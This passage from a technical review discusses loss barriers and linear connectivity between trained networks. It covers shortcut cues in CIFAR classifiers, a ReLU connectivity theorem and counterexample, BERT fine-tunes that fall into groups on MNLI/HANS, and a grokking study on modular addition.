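With both terms, the network almost completely ignored the box. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together give the class. The network was 34.6% accurate on plain images and 69.3% accurate with the box, so it still used the cue. The barrier term mattered more on this dataset, where accuracy when the image was replaced was 95.1% without it and 27.9% with both terms.

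In a third data set, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to each CIFAR-10 image. With the barrier term alone, the network reached 71.3% accuracy without the cue but only 20.1% with it, because it had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. Forcing a barrier can therefore change a network's mechanism without improving it.

### A conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two solutions, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture, the solutions must have different mechanisms. The abstract presents this as demonstrated, but the theorem in the appendix is a limited converse, showing that in a simple setting certain differences in mechanism rule out such a line.

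The theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all fixed at the same positive value. Along a zero-loss line between two such networks, the prediction for each training example must stay constant. The prediction is a sum of ReLUs, and each ReLU bends upwards wherever its neuron switches on or off. Upward bends can't cancel one another, so no neuron can switch along the line, and the two networks must have the same activation patterns. Lubana and colleagues argue that attributes of different complexity, measured by how many linear pieces are needed to separate the classes, require different patterns. Two networks that rely on attributes of different complexity therefore can't be linearly connected, however their neurons are ordered.

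A small experiment by Lubana and colleagues supports a link between linear connectivity and the attributes networks use to classify data. They trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on data in which a simple attribute, a complex one or both predicted the class. When both were predictive, the networks used only the simple one. Pairs of networks that used the same attribute were linearly connected, although pairs that used the complex attribute were connected only after their neurons were matched. Pairs that used different attributes had a loss barrier between them even after matching.

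However, neither direction holds for all networks. The following small counterexample to the conjecture is not from the paper. Network A has input weights 1, −1 and −1 and output weights 1, ½ and ½. Network B has input weights 1, 1 and −1 and output weights ½, ½ and 1. Both compute |x|, so they share every invariance. But A has one neuron for positive inputs and two for negative ones, while B has the reverse, so at least one neuron's input weight has to change sign between A and B. With the neurons in the order given, the output at the midpoint is ¾|x|, and no reordering or rescaling makes the loss zero along the whole line.

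Conversely, a straight zero-loss line can join networks with different mechanisms if the output weights can change. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, the functions |x₁ + x₂| and 1.2|x₁| differ in mechanism because only the second ignores x₂. Such a line can join networks computing these functions if each network also contains the other's neurons, with output weights of zero.

Real networks may also have approximate symmetries that matching misses. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inputs to a layer often vary in only a few directions, so a change of weights can leave the responses to those inputs almost unchanged even if it would alter the responses to others. For example, a neuron with no connection to one pixel may recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. A barrier between two networks that differ in this way would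 not mean that they respond differently to real images.

### Text classifiers that fall into groups

The cues in those experiments were artificial. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found barriers between networks that had learned different shortcuts without artificial cues. The paper compared fine-tuned copies of BERT whose training differed only in the order of the data and, for two of the three tasks, in the random starting weights of the final layer.

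In the main task, MNLI, the network decides whether one sentence implies another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The cat was scared by the dog" and the second is "The dog scared the cat", but the wrong one when the first is "The dog was scared by the cat". The diagnostic set HANS contains sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. The MNLI models that Juneja and colleagues used came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). These models performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the word-overlap pairs where the correct answer is no ranged from 5% to 55%.

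Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at every tenth of the straight line between each pair of models and recorded the pair's convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. An algorithm then sorted the models into two groups with small gaps inside each group, without using the diagnostic scores. The table gives each group's average score out of 100, which is accuracy for MNLI and other standard measures for the rest.

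| Task | Models | Ordinary data, larger group | Ordinary data, smaller group | Diagnostic data, larger group | Diagnostic data, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence imply another? | 100 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 100 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA: is a sentence acceptable English? | 48 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 57.6 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI group treat a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The larger group is sensitive to sentence structure but tends to accept any complete phrase from the first sentence, so it might wrongly infer "The dog barked" from "If the dog barked, the cat fled". The smaller group makes this mistake less often. Even the larger group scores only 30.1% on the word-overlap pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

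The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The QQP groups differ by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic data, and scores on ordinary data predict the barriers better. The smaller CoLA group is a single model, which did better than the others on the diagnostic data.

Differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the separate groups, since all the models started from the same pretrained network. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, the best match they found left the neurons in their original order, though they acknowledge that the search could have missed a better one. Longer fine-tuning didn't merge the groups. On QQP, some models near the boundary moved to the larger group, but models near the centre of either group moved further in.

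The grouping depends on the pretrained model and the fine-tuning method. Fine-tunes of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. The barriers between BERT models shrank when Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer alone before training the rest. The size of a barrier therefore doesn't show whether two models use different shortcuts unless it is compared with the barriers among many models.

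Curved paths with nearly constant loss on ordinary data still connected the two MNLI groups. The loss on the word-overlap examples rose along such a path, so networks on the same path handled those examples differently.

### Grokking and the low-loss regions of two data sets

A network's behaviour on unseen data can also change during a single run while its training loss stays low. In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on held-out ones. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* attributes the delay to a mismatch between the region of weights with low training loss and the region with low held-out loss. Training first reaches weights that fit only the training examples, and later moves to where the two regions overlap.

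The researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. When they chose that half at random, training accuracy reached 100% at around epoch 1,000, and accuracy on the other half rose much later, a delay known as grokking. They then changed only the split, so that (a, b) and (b, a) always fell in the same half. With this split, accuracy on the other half stayed low for all ten seeds. Grokking returned when they reduced the share of these mirrored pairs kept in the same half from 70% to 60%.

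The amount of information in the training set can explain the result more simply, without the geometry of the low-loss regions. Since a + b = b + a, seeing one order of a pair also gives the answer for the other. A random half of the data contains at least one order of about 75% of the pairs, but the symmetric split contains only 50%. In a separate test, the researchers kept the split random and reduced its size, and complete grokking disappeared between 45% and 40% of the data. In both experiments, the change came when the training set covered roughly two thirds of the pairs.

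Grokking requires some mismatch almost by definition, because there could be no delay if every network that fitted the training half also fitted the other half. But the symmetric split has a mismatch too, since its networks fit one half and fail on the other. The same networks fit all 9,409 examples however the data is split, so the new split does not remove the solutions that training needs to reach. The paper therefore adds a second condition, that the training data must carry enough information about the task, and says that learning rate and weight decay affect whether training reaches the overlap.

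The researchers did not directly measure the mismatch between low-loss regions. In one indirect test, they lowered the training loss while raising the held-out loss, to see how easily they could find networks that fitted only the training half. Such networks became harder to find as the data set grew, but accuracy on the training half also fell almost to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the networks may simply have become harder to train. The experiments show that the choice of training examples can prevent grokking, but not that the mismatch is the root cause of grokking.

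### What a barrier is evidence for

A grokking run follows a path of low training loss, apart from brief spikes, while accuracy on unseen sums rises from near failure to about 99%. A path of low training loss therefore doesn't show that the networks on it share a mechanism, even if training can follow the whole path. The connectivity theorems for wide networks lead to the same conclusion, because under these theorems low-loss paths connect all perfect solutions, whatever each computes on new inputs. Performance on unfamiliar text also varies along the paths from AdamW to Muon, which is consistent with this.

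A straight-line barrier is better evidence of different mechanisms if three conditions hold. Both networks should fit the data used to measure the barrier. They should be matched in a way that accounts for the architecture's symmetries, or share enough of their training to make matching unnecessary. The same procedure should also find little or no barrier between networks known to use the same mechanism. The experiment with separately trained ResNets lacks this last comparison. The MNLI groups and the fine-tuning experiments of Lubana and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions.

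A barrier can only suggest which networks to compare. To find out what they rely on, researchers have to change the networks' inputs, as Lubana and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues both did.
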